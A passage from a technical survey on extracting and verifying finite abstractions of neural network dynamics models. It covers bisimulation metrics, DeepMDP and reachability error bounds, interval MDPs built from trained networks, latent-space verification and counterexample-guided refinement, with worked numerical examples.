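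Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that a grouping of histories predicts as well as possible only if it separates all histories with different distributions over the future. On the icy road, each of the infinitely many beliefs gives a different distribution over the future, so no finite partition is exact. The process with 36 beliefs has an exact finite machine. In other cases, one can pool the transitions between small cells, as Jurgens and Crutchfield do in *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), but the resulting chain only approximates the original process. Smaller cells reduce the error, but more of them are needed.

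Markovian Circuit Tracing includes a simple test for this problem. In the easy version, knowing the current cluster reduced the average uncertainty about the next cluster from 1.371 to 1.266 nats, a unit of information. Knowing the previous cluster as well reduced it to 1.256, so the clusters are not exactly Markov, although the error is small.

### Discrete behaviour without discrete attractors

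Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks with random noise as input to reproduce the output statistics of HMMs with two to five hidden states. Each network had only one fixed point, rather than an attractor for each hidden state, so a search for fixed points would suggest a machine with one state. The noise keeps the network's state moving around closed orbits, where it lingers in slow regions and jumps quickly from one to the next.

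The number of slow regions can also be misleading. When Torre and colleagues increased the number of hidden states in a chain-shaped HMM, the networks didn't form more slow regions along the orbit. They produced the finer differences by changing how the output layer maps the orbit to outputs.

In a network trained on the two-state HMM, Torre and colleagues traced the jumps to two groups of three neurons. Silencing these neurons trapped the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Interfering with neurons outside this circuit left the switching intact. This is good causal evidence for two regions connected by jumps, but it doesn't show that the probability of a jump is constant within a region, as a two-state Markov chain would require.

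### Tests for a claim of faithfulness

If a finite model is faithful to a network, it should pass the following tests on data that was not used to extract it.

| Test | Evidence against the abstraction |
|---|---|
| Run both models on new sequences, including long and rare ones | their outputs differ |
| Take histories that the abstraction merges and try many continuations | the network's outputs differ |
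| Take histories that it separates and try many continuations | the network's outputs never differ |
| Repeat the extraction with shuffled labels, an untrained network and recent inputs alone | a control does equally well |
| Swap latent states that have the same recent inputs | swaps within a state matter, or swaps between states don't |
| Force a state, a wrong state and a random change of equal size | the wrong state or random change works equally well |
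| Predict the next state with and without the previous one | the previous state improves the prediction |

A world model needs separate tests for each action, because two latent states may behave alike under "brake" and differently under "accelerate". X measured only the immediate output after a swap, but the tests should run for several steps to check that the network's later predictions match the path the finite model takes from the new state. All of these tests rely on samples, so passing them makes an abstraction more credible but does not prove that it is sound.

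## Bisimulation metrics and error bounds for latent models

Exact bisimulation is too strict for learned models. If two latent states have the same label, but one leads to failure with probability 0.200 and the other with probability 0.201, bisimulation separates them just as it would if the second probability were 1. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "all-or-nothing" nature of bisimulation. Learned probabilities nearly always differ slightly, even for states that are equivalent in the environment. A bisimulation metric instead gives a distance between states, which limits how wrong a model checker's answer can be.

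### Distances between distributions

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the differences:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. If $P$ is a heap of sand and $Q$ is the shape we want, it is the least work needed to move the sand, where work is the amount moved times the distance:

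$$W_d(P, Q) = \inf_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\lambda}\,[\,d(x,y)\,]$$

Each $\lambda$ is a plan that specifies how much probability to move from each $x$ to each $y$.

If one model puts a car at exactly 0 m and another at exactly 0.01 m, the total variation distance between their predictions is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 m. In a finite latent space with no natural geometry, we can set the distance between any two different states to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the total variation distance.

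### The metric as a fixed point

Two states should be close if they have the same label and lead to states that are themselves close. This definition is circular, but an equation can express it. For a fixed policy, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max\{\,\mathbf{1}[\ell(s_1) \neq \ell(s_2)],\;\; \gamma\, W_d(P(\cdot|s_1), P(\cdot|s_2))\,\}$$

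where $\ell$ is the labelling and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later differences count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an event 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as one happening now.

Suppose a vehicle with good brakes crashes with probability 0.01 at each step, and one with worn brakes crashes with probability 0.02. Otherwise their brakes stay as they are. Let $d$ be the distance between "good" and "worn". The cheapest plan moves 0.98 of the probability from "good" to "worn" at cost $d$ and 0.01 from "good" to "crashed" at cost 1. The equation becomes

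$$d = 0.99\,(0.98\,d + 0.01)$$

Starting from $d = 0$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.0099, 0.0195 and 0.0288, then 0.316 after a hundred updates, and converges to 0.332. Each update multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the iteration converges to the same unique solution from any starting value. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

A difference of 0.01 per step has grown into a distance of 0.33. The discounted probability of crashing, in which a crash after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$, is 0.497 with good brakes and 0.664 with worn ones, a difference of 0.167. The metric is larger because it is the largest difference over a family of discounted properties, and eventually crashing is only one of them.

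If rewards matter instead of labels, the equation is

$$d(s_1, s_2) = (1-\gamma)\,|R(s_1) - R(s_2)| + \gamma\, W_d(P(\cdot|s_1), P(\cdot|s_2))$$

Gelada and colleagues use a version that takes the largest value over all actions, so it doesn't depend on a policy.

Calculating the metric directly takes a lot of computation. A model with 1,000 states has 499,500 pairs, and every update requires solving a transport problem for each pair. Delgrange and colleagues call this intractable in practice, especially in continuous spaces. It is much easier to measure a model's error over a single step and prove how far that error can accumulate.

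### The DeepMDP bound

Gelada and colleagues define a DeepMDP as an encoder $\phi$, a latent transition $\bar P$ and a latent reward function $\bar R$. Training minimises two losses. The reward loss is the difference between the true and predicted reward. The transition loss compares two distributions over next latent states. The first comes from running the original system for one step and encoding the result, and the second comes from encoding the current state and applying the latent transition.

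$$L_P(s, a) = W\big(\phi P(\cdot|s,a),\; \bar P(\cdot|\phi(s), a)\big)$$

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a policy, and let $\bar Q$ be the same quantity in the latent model. If $L_R^\infty$ and $L_P^\infty$ are the largest losses over all states and actions, then

$$|Q(s,a) - \bar Q(\phi(s),a)| \le \frac{L_R^\infty + \gamma K L_P^\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

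The constant $K$ limits how fast the latent model's values can change with distance in the latent space. For safety properties it can be very large. If two latent states are 0.01 apart and only one is about to lead to a crash, $K$ is about 100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a transition loss of 0.001 then gives a bound of 9.9 on the error in a probability. Gelada and colleagues give a similar example from the video game Pong, where a state's value would be a step function of the paddle's position if the game were deterministic.

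To keep $K$ finite, Gelada and colleagues assume that one latent step never increases the distance between two states by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ is at most 100 times the corresponding constant for rewards if distances don't grow, and at most 10,000 times if they grow by 1% per step. At 2% growth, the formula gives no finite bound. They acknowledge that the assumption is relatively strong, although it isn't needed for tasks that end after a limited time. Total variation avoids the assumption because it replaces $K$ with the largest possible value, which is 1 for a probability.

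Researchers can rarely measure the largest loss over all states, because data from many regions may be missing. Gelada and colleagues therefore also prove a local bound that uses losses averaged over the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time a given policy spends taking each action in each state. This bound limits only the average error under the same distribution.

### A bound on discounted reachability

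Delgrange and colleagues extend the local bound to finite latent models and properties such as "reach failure". They assume that the encoder preserves labels and that the system has a single stationary distribution under every policy. The second assumption holds for tasks that restart after each episode. Let $V(s)$ be the true discounted probability of reaching failure from $s$, and $\bar V$ its counterpart in the latent model. The average gap between them is at most

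$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L_P$ is now the average total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions over next latent states.

The proof splits the gap at the current state into two parts. One is the gap at the next state, multiplied by $\gamma$. The other comes from predicting the wrong next latent state, and is at most $\gamma L_P$ on average because $\bar V$ lies between 0 and 1. Under the stationary distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the average gap $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma L_P$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

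| $\gamma$ | Steps until an event counts half | Bound if $L_P = 0.0001$ | Bound if $L_P = 0.001$ | Bound if $L_P = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.0999 | 0.999 | 9.99 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.001 limits the average error to 0.099, which could be useful. A loss of 0.01 would be excellent for most learned models, but it only limits the average error to 0.99, which barely constrains a probability.

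The bound is nearly tight for small losses and looser for larger ones. Suppose the environment never fails, but the model assigns failure a probability of 0.0001 at every step. The error in discounted failure probability is then 0.0098, and the bound is 0.0099. If the model instead assigns failure a probability of 0.01 at every step, the error is 0.50 and the bound is 0.99.

A discounted failure probability can also be well below the ordinary one. The three-state vehicle that starts in the safe state is certain to fail eventually, but its discounted failure probability at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.66. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this number approaches the ordinary probability, but the error bound grows without limit. A small discounted probability still limits the chance of failure in short runs. If it is 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the probability of failing within 100 steps is at most $0.01 / 0.99^{100}$,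 or about 0.027.

### Estimating the loss from samples

Measuring $L_P$ directly requires the whole distribution of next states after each state and action. An agent in an unknown environment sees only one next state each time. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate a different quantity, the average of one minus the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next:

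$$\hat L_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\,1 - \bar P(\phi(s_{t+1}) \,|\, \phi(s_t), a_t)\,\big]$$

To estimate this and the reward loss within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they require

$$T \ge \left\lceil \frac{-\ln(\delta/4)}{2\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

steps. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this gives 21,911 steps. However, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the reachability bound when $\gamma = 0.99$. Determining the bound itself to within 0.01 takes about 215 million steps by the same formula.

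The proof assumes the steps are independent draws from the stationary distribution. Consecutive steps in a real run are not independent, and the formula doesn't correct for this. If a vehicle stays on an icy road for 20,000 steps at a time, 21,911 consecutive steps may cover only one or two stretches of road, and the loss estimated from them could be far from the long-run average.

A more basic problem is that $\hat L_P$ estimates an upper bound on $L_P$ that can be large even for a perfect model. Suppose a state has two equally likely successors and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The model's distribution matches the true one, so $L_P = 0$. But the model assigns only 0.5 to whichever successor occurs, so the estimated loss is 0.5.

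This can make a worse model look better. Suppose the three-state vehicle returns to safe one step after each failure. An exact copy has a true loss of zero and an expected estimated loss of 0.204. A second model merges safe and warning into a single "running" state, which moves to failure with the average probability of 0.02.

| Model | True loss | Expected estimated loss | Reachability bound from the estimate |
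|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy | 0 | 0.204 | 20.2 |
| safe and warning merged | 0.035 | 0.038 | 3.8 |

The merged model gives a vehicle in the warning state a 2% chance of failing at the next step, when the true probability is 20%. Yet its estimated loss is less than a fifth of the exact copy's, because there is less to predict with fewer states. Selecting the model with the lower estimated loss would therefore wrongly favor the merged model.

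### Losses measured in practice

The estimated transition losses in the 2021 paper were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these values bound the expected bisimulation distance, but their inequality multiplies the loss by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is greater than 1 when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) reports the following losses for a later method, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column is the loss multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$.

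| Control task | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Bound on the reachability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 512 | 0.400 | 40 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 1,024 | 0.382 | 38 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13 |
| Pendulum (swing up and balance a pendulum) | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53 |

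These bounds are all too loose to constrain a probability. For CartPole, the discounted failure probability in the latent model was 0.032, and the bound allows an error of up to 40. The models may still be accurate, but the theorem provides no evidence that they are.

Delgrange and colleagues expect the true loss to often be lower than the estimate. This is right for random environments, but in a deterministic environment the two are equal, because the observed next state is the only possible one. The standard versions of most of these tasks have deterministic physics, so the large losses for those tasks probably come from coarse latent states or poorly learned transitions, not from the estimation method.

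Coarse states can produce a large loss, and therefore a large error bound, even when the actual error is small. Suppose a car moves 1 m per step through cells that are 10 m wide, and a Markov chain on the cells leaves each cell with probability 0.1 per step. The loss is 0.1 at the first nine positions in a cell and 0.9 at the last. The average loss is 0.18, which gives an error bound of 17.8, but the average error in the discounted probability of reaching the next cell is only about 0.04.

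Estimation is much easier if the original system is a trained dynamics model rather than the environment. A program can restart the network in the same latent state and draw thousands of successors, which gives a direct estimate of $L_P$. It can also draw independent histories instead of relying on one long run. However, the result measures faithfulness only to the network, not to the environment, and the factor of 99 still applies.

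### Rare states, starting states and other policies

For two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that share a latent state, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

$$d(s_1, s_2) \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right)$$

where $\xi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$. Gelada and colleagues' local bound for pairs of states contains the same division. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_P = 0.0001$, the first factor is 0.0099. If the policy spends 10% of its time in each state, the distance is at most 0.198. If it spends only 0.1% of its time in one of them, the bound rises to 10, although the distance can't exceed 1.

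The bound is weakest for rare states because the loss is an average. An average gap of 0.005 still allows a gap of 1 in a region where the system spends 0.5% of its time, and the states just before a crash may be such a region. In a continuous space, a single state usually has probability zero, so the inequality does not limit the gap there.

The starting state is often rare too. If every episode starts in the same state and lasts 200 steps, that state accounts for one step in 200, so its gap could be 200 times the average. With $L_P = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound at the start is 19.8. Yet a model checker usually has to compute the probability of failure from this state. Delgrange and colleagues partly address this in their 2023 paper by running the policy and comparing its discounted reward from the starting state with the latent model's. The differences ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander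 to 4.33 for Pendulum. The check is useful, but it covers rewards rather than failures and comes with no guarantee.

The local bound also applies only to the policy that produced the samples. When a model checker computes the worst case over all policies, the result may depend on actions that this policy never took, and the average loss does not cover those actions. The global bound would cover a much wider range of policies, but it requires the largest loss over all states and actions.

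### Training encoders with these metrics

Bisimulation metrics have been more successful as a guide for learning representations. In the video game Asteroids, the colours of the asteroids vary at random and don't affect play, so two screens that differ only in colour are bisimilar. An encoder trained to reproduce the image has to store the colours, while one trained to predict rewards and transitions can ignore them. Gelada and colleagues report that a DeepMDP recovered the simple structure behind the images of an artificial environment, and that adding its losses when training an ordinary game-playing agent greatly improved performance on Atari games. Their experiments treat the dynamics as deterministic, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to the distance between two points.

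Several later methods, including those of Castro and colleagues (2021) and Amy Zhang and colleagues (2021), also train encoders so that nearby latent states behave similarly. Their latent spaces are continuous, so they would still need to be divided into finitely many states before model checking.

The transition loss alone can't train a useful encoder, because if the encoder maps every state to the same point, the latent model predicts the next point perfectly and the loss is zero. Rewards prevent this collapse only where they differ. If a robot receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal, and the training data never reaches that goal, the reward version of the metric is zero between all states in the data. Gelada and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem, in which competition between the transition and reward losses kept training in poor local minima for a long time before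 it found a good representation.

Preserving the labels guarantees that failure keeps its own latent state, but it doesn't stop safe and warning from merging, as in the example above. The autoencoders that Delgrange and colleagues train on versions of these losses need other loss terms to keep such states apart.

Training can also minimise the KL divergence as a substitute for total variation, because it is easier to optimise. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. To guarantee a transition loss of at most 0.001 this way, the average KL divergence must be at most 0.000002, so a training loss that looks negligible may still be far too large for a useful safety bound.

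## Sound finite abstractions from reachability analysis

The error bounds in the previous section are averages over the states that a policy visits, so they can allow large errors in rare states. Reachability analysis instead bounds which states the network can reach from every state in a region, including states that no run has visited. This requires accurate knowledge of the dynamics. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that such knowledge is often missing for physical systems. For a trained network, the weights provide it.

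### Cells and transitions

A program divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from states in that cell, then adds a transition from the cell to every cell the set touches. If the set extends beyond the divided region, the program also adds a transition to an extra "outside" state, which usually counts as unsafe.

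Take the network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x + 0.2)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, divided into four equal cells. Since $f$ never decreases, its values at the two ends of a cell give the exact range of outputs for that cell.

| Cell | Values of $x$ | Values of $f(x)$ | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.325 | q1, q2 |
| q2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.325 to 0.45 | q2 |
| q3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.575 | q2, q3 |
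| q4 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.575 to 0.7 | q3 |

The abstraction is sound because the set computed for a cell contains the successor of every point in that cell, so every step of the network has a matching transition.

No cell has a transition to q4, so no path enters q4 after the start, and therefore no run of the network does either. If q4 represented a crash, these four range calculations would prove that the network never crashes from any starting point below 0.75, however long it runs.

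### Bounding larger networks

In a network with many layers, computing the exact range usually takes too much computation. Interval arithmetic is the substitute that takes the least. It passes a range through the network one layer at a time, but ignores that the units in a layer depend on the same input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x)$ equals $f(x)$ everywhere between 0 and 1. On q4, the first unit ranges from 0.95 to 1.2 and the second from 0.375 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives the difference a range of 0.45 to 0.825, which overlaps q2, q3 and q4. The abstraction is still sound, but q4 now has a transition to itself, so the proof that nothing re-enters q4 fails.

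Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input by bounding each unit above and below with linear functions of $x$. On q4, both units have positive inputs, so they are exactly linear and the method computes their difference, $0.5x + 0.2$, without error. The method loses precision only when a ReLU's input can be negative or positive within the cell. If that input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, the upper bound is a straight line that rises from 0 to 0.3 over this range, which is 0.075 too high when the input is zero. These errors grow from layer to layer, but smaller cells reduce them.

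### Loops that the network never follows

Every run of the example network reaches q2 within three steps. The run from 0 goes to 0.2 and then 0.3, and the run from 1 goes to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475. The abstraction doesn't imply this, because its transition from q1 to itself allows a path that stays in q1 forever, which is a spurious counterexample. The loop on q2 does match a real run, because the network has a fixed point at 0.4 and can stay there.

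Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, build abstractions of this kind for networks that model human handwriting, and distinguish between the two sorts of loop. They propose using recorded runs to choose which loops to remove, on the assumption that runs stay only briefly in a cell where the network can't remain forever. But short visits don't prove that the network can't remain, because the cell could contain an unstable fixed point that none of the recorded runs hit. Even the loop on q1 represents a real move, from 0 to 0.2, so removing it would let a checker accept the false claim that the network always leaves q1 after one step.

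One can avoid cells altogether with a certificate, a function of the state that changes in a prescribed way at every step. In the example, the distance $|x - 0.4|$ works because it halves at each step. It starts at 0.6 or less, so after three steps it is at most 0.075, and every point that close to 0.4 is in q2. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, recommends certificates because abstractions tend to be either slow to build or very large. Finding a suitable function is difficult, so Abate trains a second neural network as the certificate and checks it with a solver. Splitting q1 into smaller cells also removes the loop, as the next section explains.

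### Intervals for noisy dynamics

Suppose the next state is $f(x)$ plus noise drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. The next state is then equally likely to be anywhere in a window of width 0.2 centred on $f(x)$. From q2, $f(x)$ lies between 0.325 and 0.45, and the probability of staying in q2 is the share of the window that overlaps it:

- If $f(x)$ is between 0.35 and 0.4, the whole window fits inside q2 and the probability is 1.
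- If $f(x) = 0.325$, the window begins at 0.225. An eighth of it is in q1, so the probability is 0.875.
- As $f(x)$ approaches 0.45, the end of the window approaches 0.55. A quarter of it is then in q3, so the probability falls to 0.75.

The interval for staying in q2 is therefore [0.75, 1]. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| From | To q1 | To q2 | To q3 | To q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
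| q1 | [0.125, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.875] | 0 | 0 |
| q2 | [0, 0.125] | [0.75, 1] | [0, 0.25] | 0 |
| q3 | 0 | [0.125, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.875] | 0 |
| q4 | 0 | [0, 0.125] | [0.75, 1] | [0, 0.25] |

This is an interval MDP with a single action. A model with several actions needs one such table per action. With the noise, a run can stay in q4 for a while, but it still never returns after leaving because no other cell leads there.

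Noise also lets the checker prove that the system reaches q2. The probability of staying in q1 is now at most 0.75 per step, so the probability of staying there for $n$ steps is at most $0.75^n$, which tends to zero. The other two cells also have upper bounds below 1, so the checker can prove that every run reaches q2 with probability 1.

The bounds become looser over several steps. The table gives a lower bound of $0.75^2 = 0.5625$ on the probability of staying in q2 for two steps, while the true minimum is about 0.69. The abstraction records only the cell, so the bound has to allow for the state being near the upper edge of q2 again after the first step.

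A lower bound of zero can mean that some points in the cell can't make the transition, as with the move from q2 to q1. It can also mean that the computed set is too wide and no point can make it. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces zero bounds in one of its constructions to this second cause.

### Interval MDPs from trained networks

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, apply this construction to trained feed-forward networks with Gaussian noise, using a separate network for each action. They first change coordinates so that the noise is independent and has variance 1 in every coordinate. If the network's output is $m$, the probability of landing in a rectangular cell with sides $[a_i, b_i]$ is

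$$\prod_i \big(\Phi(b_i - m_i) - \Phi(a_i - m_i)\big)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Linear relaxation gives a box that contains every possible $m$. In each coordinate, the probability is highest when $m_i$ is closest to the centre of the target cell and lowest when it is farthest away. The program can therefore compute both bounds by evaluating the formula at two points. The same rule gives the interval for q2 above. The probability is 1 when $f(x)$ is at the centre of q2, 0.375, and 0.75 when $f(x)$ is 0.45, its farthest value from the centre.

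A form of value iteration then finds the strategy with the best worst-case probability of completing the task. Adams and colleagues prove that the strategy's true success probability lies between the lower and upper bounds computed from the abstraction. They label a starting cell "yes" if the lower bound is at least 0.95, "no" if the upper bound is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. A "no" applies only to the chosen strategy, and some "no" cells became "yes" when smaller cells led to a better strategy.

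| State dimensions | Hidden layers × units | Actions | Cells in final abstraction | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 20 | 4 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| 3 (car passing an obstacle) | 4 × 50 | 7 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 5 × 100 | 3 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

In the five-dimensional case, they could label a large part of the space "yes" or "no". These results for trained networks are useful, and the guarantees cover every point in a cell. But the networks are small and predict a handful of state variables directly, without an encoder or a recurrent memory. Adams and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. Gaussian noise can also move the state from any cell to any other, so an abstraction with 15,000 cells and three actions requires up to 675 million probability intervals.

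### Getting more from the same cells

An interval MDP bounds the probability of each target cell separately, which discards information. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, illustrate this with a system whose noise they divide into five equally likely parts. From cell $s_1$, the first part leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$, the second to $s_2$ or $s_3$, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to $s_5$ or $s_6$. The resulting intervals allow a probability of 0.2 for $s_1$, 0.4 each for $s_2$ and $s_3$, and zero for the rest. The system cannot have this distribution, because the fifth part of the noise takes it to $s_5$ or $s_6$ with probability 0.2.

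Their set-valued MDP keeps this information. It assigns the probability of each part of the noise to the whole set of cells that this part can reach, and then lets an imagined opponent choose a cell from the set. The worst-case value of an action is

$$\sum_c P(c)\, \min_{s' \in S_c} V(s')$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of noise part $c$, and $S_c$ is the set of cells it can reach. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of the state space and the noise, these bounds are never looser than those of the interval MDP. The table gives average guaranteed success probabilities over 100 random starting cells.

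| System | Cells | Parts of the noise | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-D vehicle | 27,001 | 37 | 0.048 | 0.411 |
| 3-D vehicle | 27,001 | 101 | 0.479 | 0.707 |
| temperature in four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.857 | 0.975 |

In simulation, the vehicle succeeded about 87% to 91% of the time and the temperature controller always succeeded, so much of the shortfall in the interval MDP's guarantees came from the abstraction. The improvement takes more computation, and with 101 noise parts, finding a controller for the vehicle took 24 minutes instead of 7. These systems have known equations, but the method needs only bounds on where each cell can go, and linear relaxation could provide those bounds for a neural network.

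If the noise in each coordinate is independent, the abstraction can also store bounds on transition probabilities separately for each coordinate. With four coordinates and ten intervals in each, every pair of cell and action needs 40 bounds instead of 10,000. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reports guaranteed probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than those of an ordinary interval MDP, with up to 23 times less memory, on systems with up to four dimensions. Part of the gain arises because the bounds are estimated from samples, and each estimate is more precise when there are fewer quantities to estimate. That part would disappear for a network with known weights and noise.

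### Building the abstraction in a latent space

Dividing the state space directly into a grid would need far too many cells when the state contains many sensor readings. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) train an encoder that compresses the state to two dimensions and build the cells in that smaller space. They consider deterministic systems with unknown equations, observed through pairs of successive states.

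Compression can merge states that evolve differently. In one of their examples, $x' = x + y$ and $y' = 0.1x - y$, and the encoder keeps only $z = x + y$. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have $z = 1$, but the next value of $z$ is 1.1 from the first and 0 from the second. The latent dynamics must therefore map each $z$ to a set of possible successors, and a sound abstraction must include the whole set.

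The encoder is an input-convex network, so each output is a convex function of the input. Reed and colleagues also require strictly increasing activation functions and weight matrices of full rank. These rules are meant to ensure that the successors of each latent point form one connected set, but they don't guarantee this. For example, the function $\mathrm{softplus}(x) + \mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ satisfies them but takes the same value at 1 and −1 and lower values in between. Reed and colleagues mention an additional check on the encoder's derivatives, which this function fails at zero. The method fills in any gaps in the set of successors, which would make the transition bounds looser.

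The program finds where an unsafe region lies in the latent space by encoding points sampled from the region, taking their convex hull and expanding the hull by a safety margin. For the goal, it keeps only latent points that no state outside the goal can map to. Errors from overlapping regions can therefore only make the result more cautious. The guarantee for the original system covers only the "yes" cells. In the six-dimensional test with an obstacle, about 60% of runs from cells labelled as certain to fail reached the goal safely.

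Reed and colleagues model the latent dynamics with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each input. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and here a neural network learns part of the kernel. To represent a set of successors, the model has an extra input $c$ that selects one member of the set. If $g(z, c)$ is the true successor, the error satisfies

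$$|\mu(z, c) - g(z, c)| \le B\,\sigma(z, c)$$

in each coordinate, where $B$ limits how complicated $g$ can be, as measured by the kernel. With $B = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the prediction could be wrong by up to 0.1. The program bounds $\mu$ over all points in a cell and all values of $c$, widens the result by the largest error, and adds a transition to every cell it touches.

If every path from a latent cell reaches the goal safely, so does every run of the original system that starts in a state encoded into that cell. Reed and colleagues give this result with at least 99.99% confidence. That confidence level applies to the sampling used to map the regions, and the Gaussian-process bound depends on separate assumptions. The results below are averages over five trials, all with two latent dimensions.

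| Original system | Time to build the abstraction | Share of latent volume verified |
|---|---|---|
| 3-D | 495 seconds | 100% |
| 6-D | 1,817 seconds | 100% |
| 6-D with an obstacle | 4,227 seconds | 47% |
| 26-D robot | 6,239 seconds | 48% |

In the three-dimensional case, an abstraction learned from data in the original space failed because of self-loops like the one on q1. The encoder removed those loops by mixing slow and fast coordinates. However, an abstraction that used the exact equations in the original three dimensions also verified every state.

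The 26-dimensional robot's state consists of its position in the plane and 24 distance readings, and a neural network steers it around obstacles towards a goal. On a fixed map, the position determines all the readings, so the states that can occur form a two-dimensional surface. Reed and colleagues observe that the latent space looks like a flipped and scaled copy of the map. The experiment shows that their method can discover this structure from data, but it is weak evidence about how well the method works on systems with 26 independent variables.

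The 48% is also a share of latent volume, which may differ from the share of robot positions. Some of the remaining cells contain both safe and unsafe starting states. In one such cell near an obstacle, one run reached the goal and another violated the specification.

The guarantee assumes that the whole state is visible, that the dynamics are free of noise, and that the user knows which states the system can reach in one step from the region under study. It also assumes that the kernel can represent the latent dynamics, that the value of $B$ is valid, and that there is enough data to learn the kernel accurately. Nazeri and colleagues describe obtaining valid error bounds as a significant challenge when the kernel's settings are unknown.

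The robot fits these assumptions poorly because its distance readings jump at the edges of obstacles, while the kernel represents only very smooth functions. Reed and colleagues argue that the extra input $c$ lets a continuous function account for the jumps, and that functions in the kernel's family can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. But if the true function is outside the family, closer approximations need ever larger values of $B$, which increase the error bound.

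The method's dynamics model is a Gaussian process with a learned kernel, fitted for this purpose, rather than an arbitrary trained world model. Reed and colleagues also train a neural transition model and a decoder alongside the encoder, but they don't build the abstraction from them because neither comes with a guarantee. To apply the result to an existing world model, one could treat that network as the unknown system and sample its transitions. The network would have to be deterministic, and one would still need to train a new convex encoder and justify a value of $B$ for the network's dynamics.

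## Refining an abstraction with counterexamples

Narrowing every cell of a sound abstraction can remove spurious counterexamples, but at the cost of many new cells in regions where the abstraction was already precise enough. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) narrows only the cells that cause a problem. The program repeats four steps:

1. Check the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it also holds for the network, and the program stops.
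2. Otherwise, take the counterexample path that the checker returns.
3. Test whether the network can follow this path from some state in the path's first cell. If it can, the network really violates the property, and the program stops.
4. If it can't, the path is spurious. Split one or more cells on the path, recompute their transitions and start again.

Like L*, this method uses counterexamples to revise its model, but its abstraction stays sound after every split, whereas the L* automaton can miss real behaviour at any stage.

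### Seven cells for the ReLU example

The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x + 0.2)$ always reaches q2, the cell from 0.25 to 0.5, but the four-cell abstraction doesn't prove it because q1 and q3 have transitions to themselves. Suppose the checker returns the path that stays in q1 forever. Applying the network twice gives

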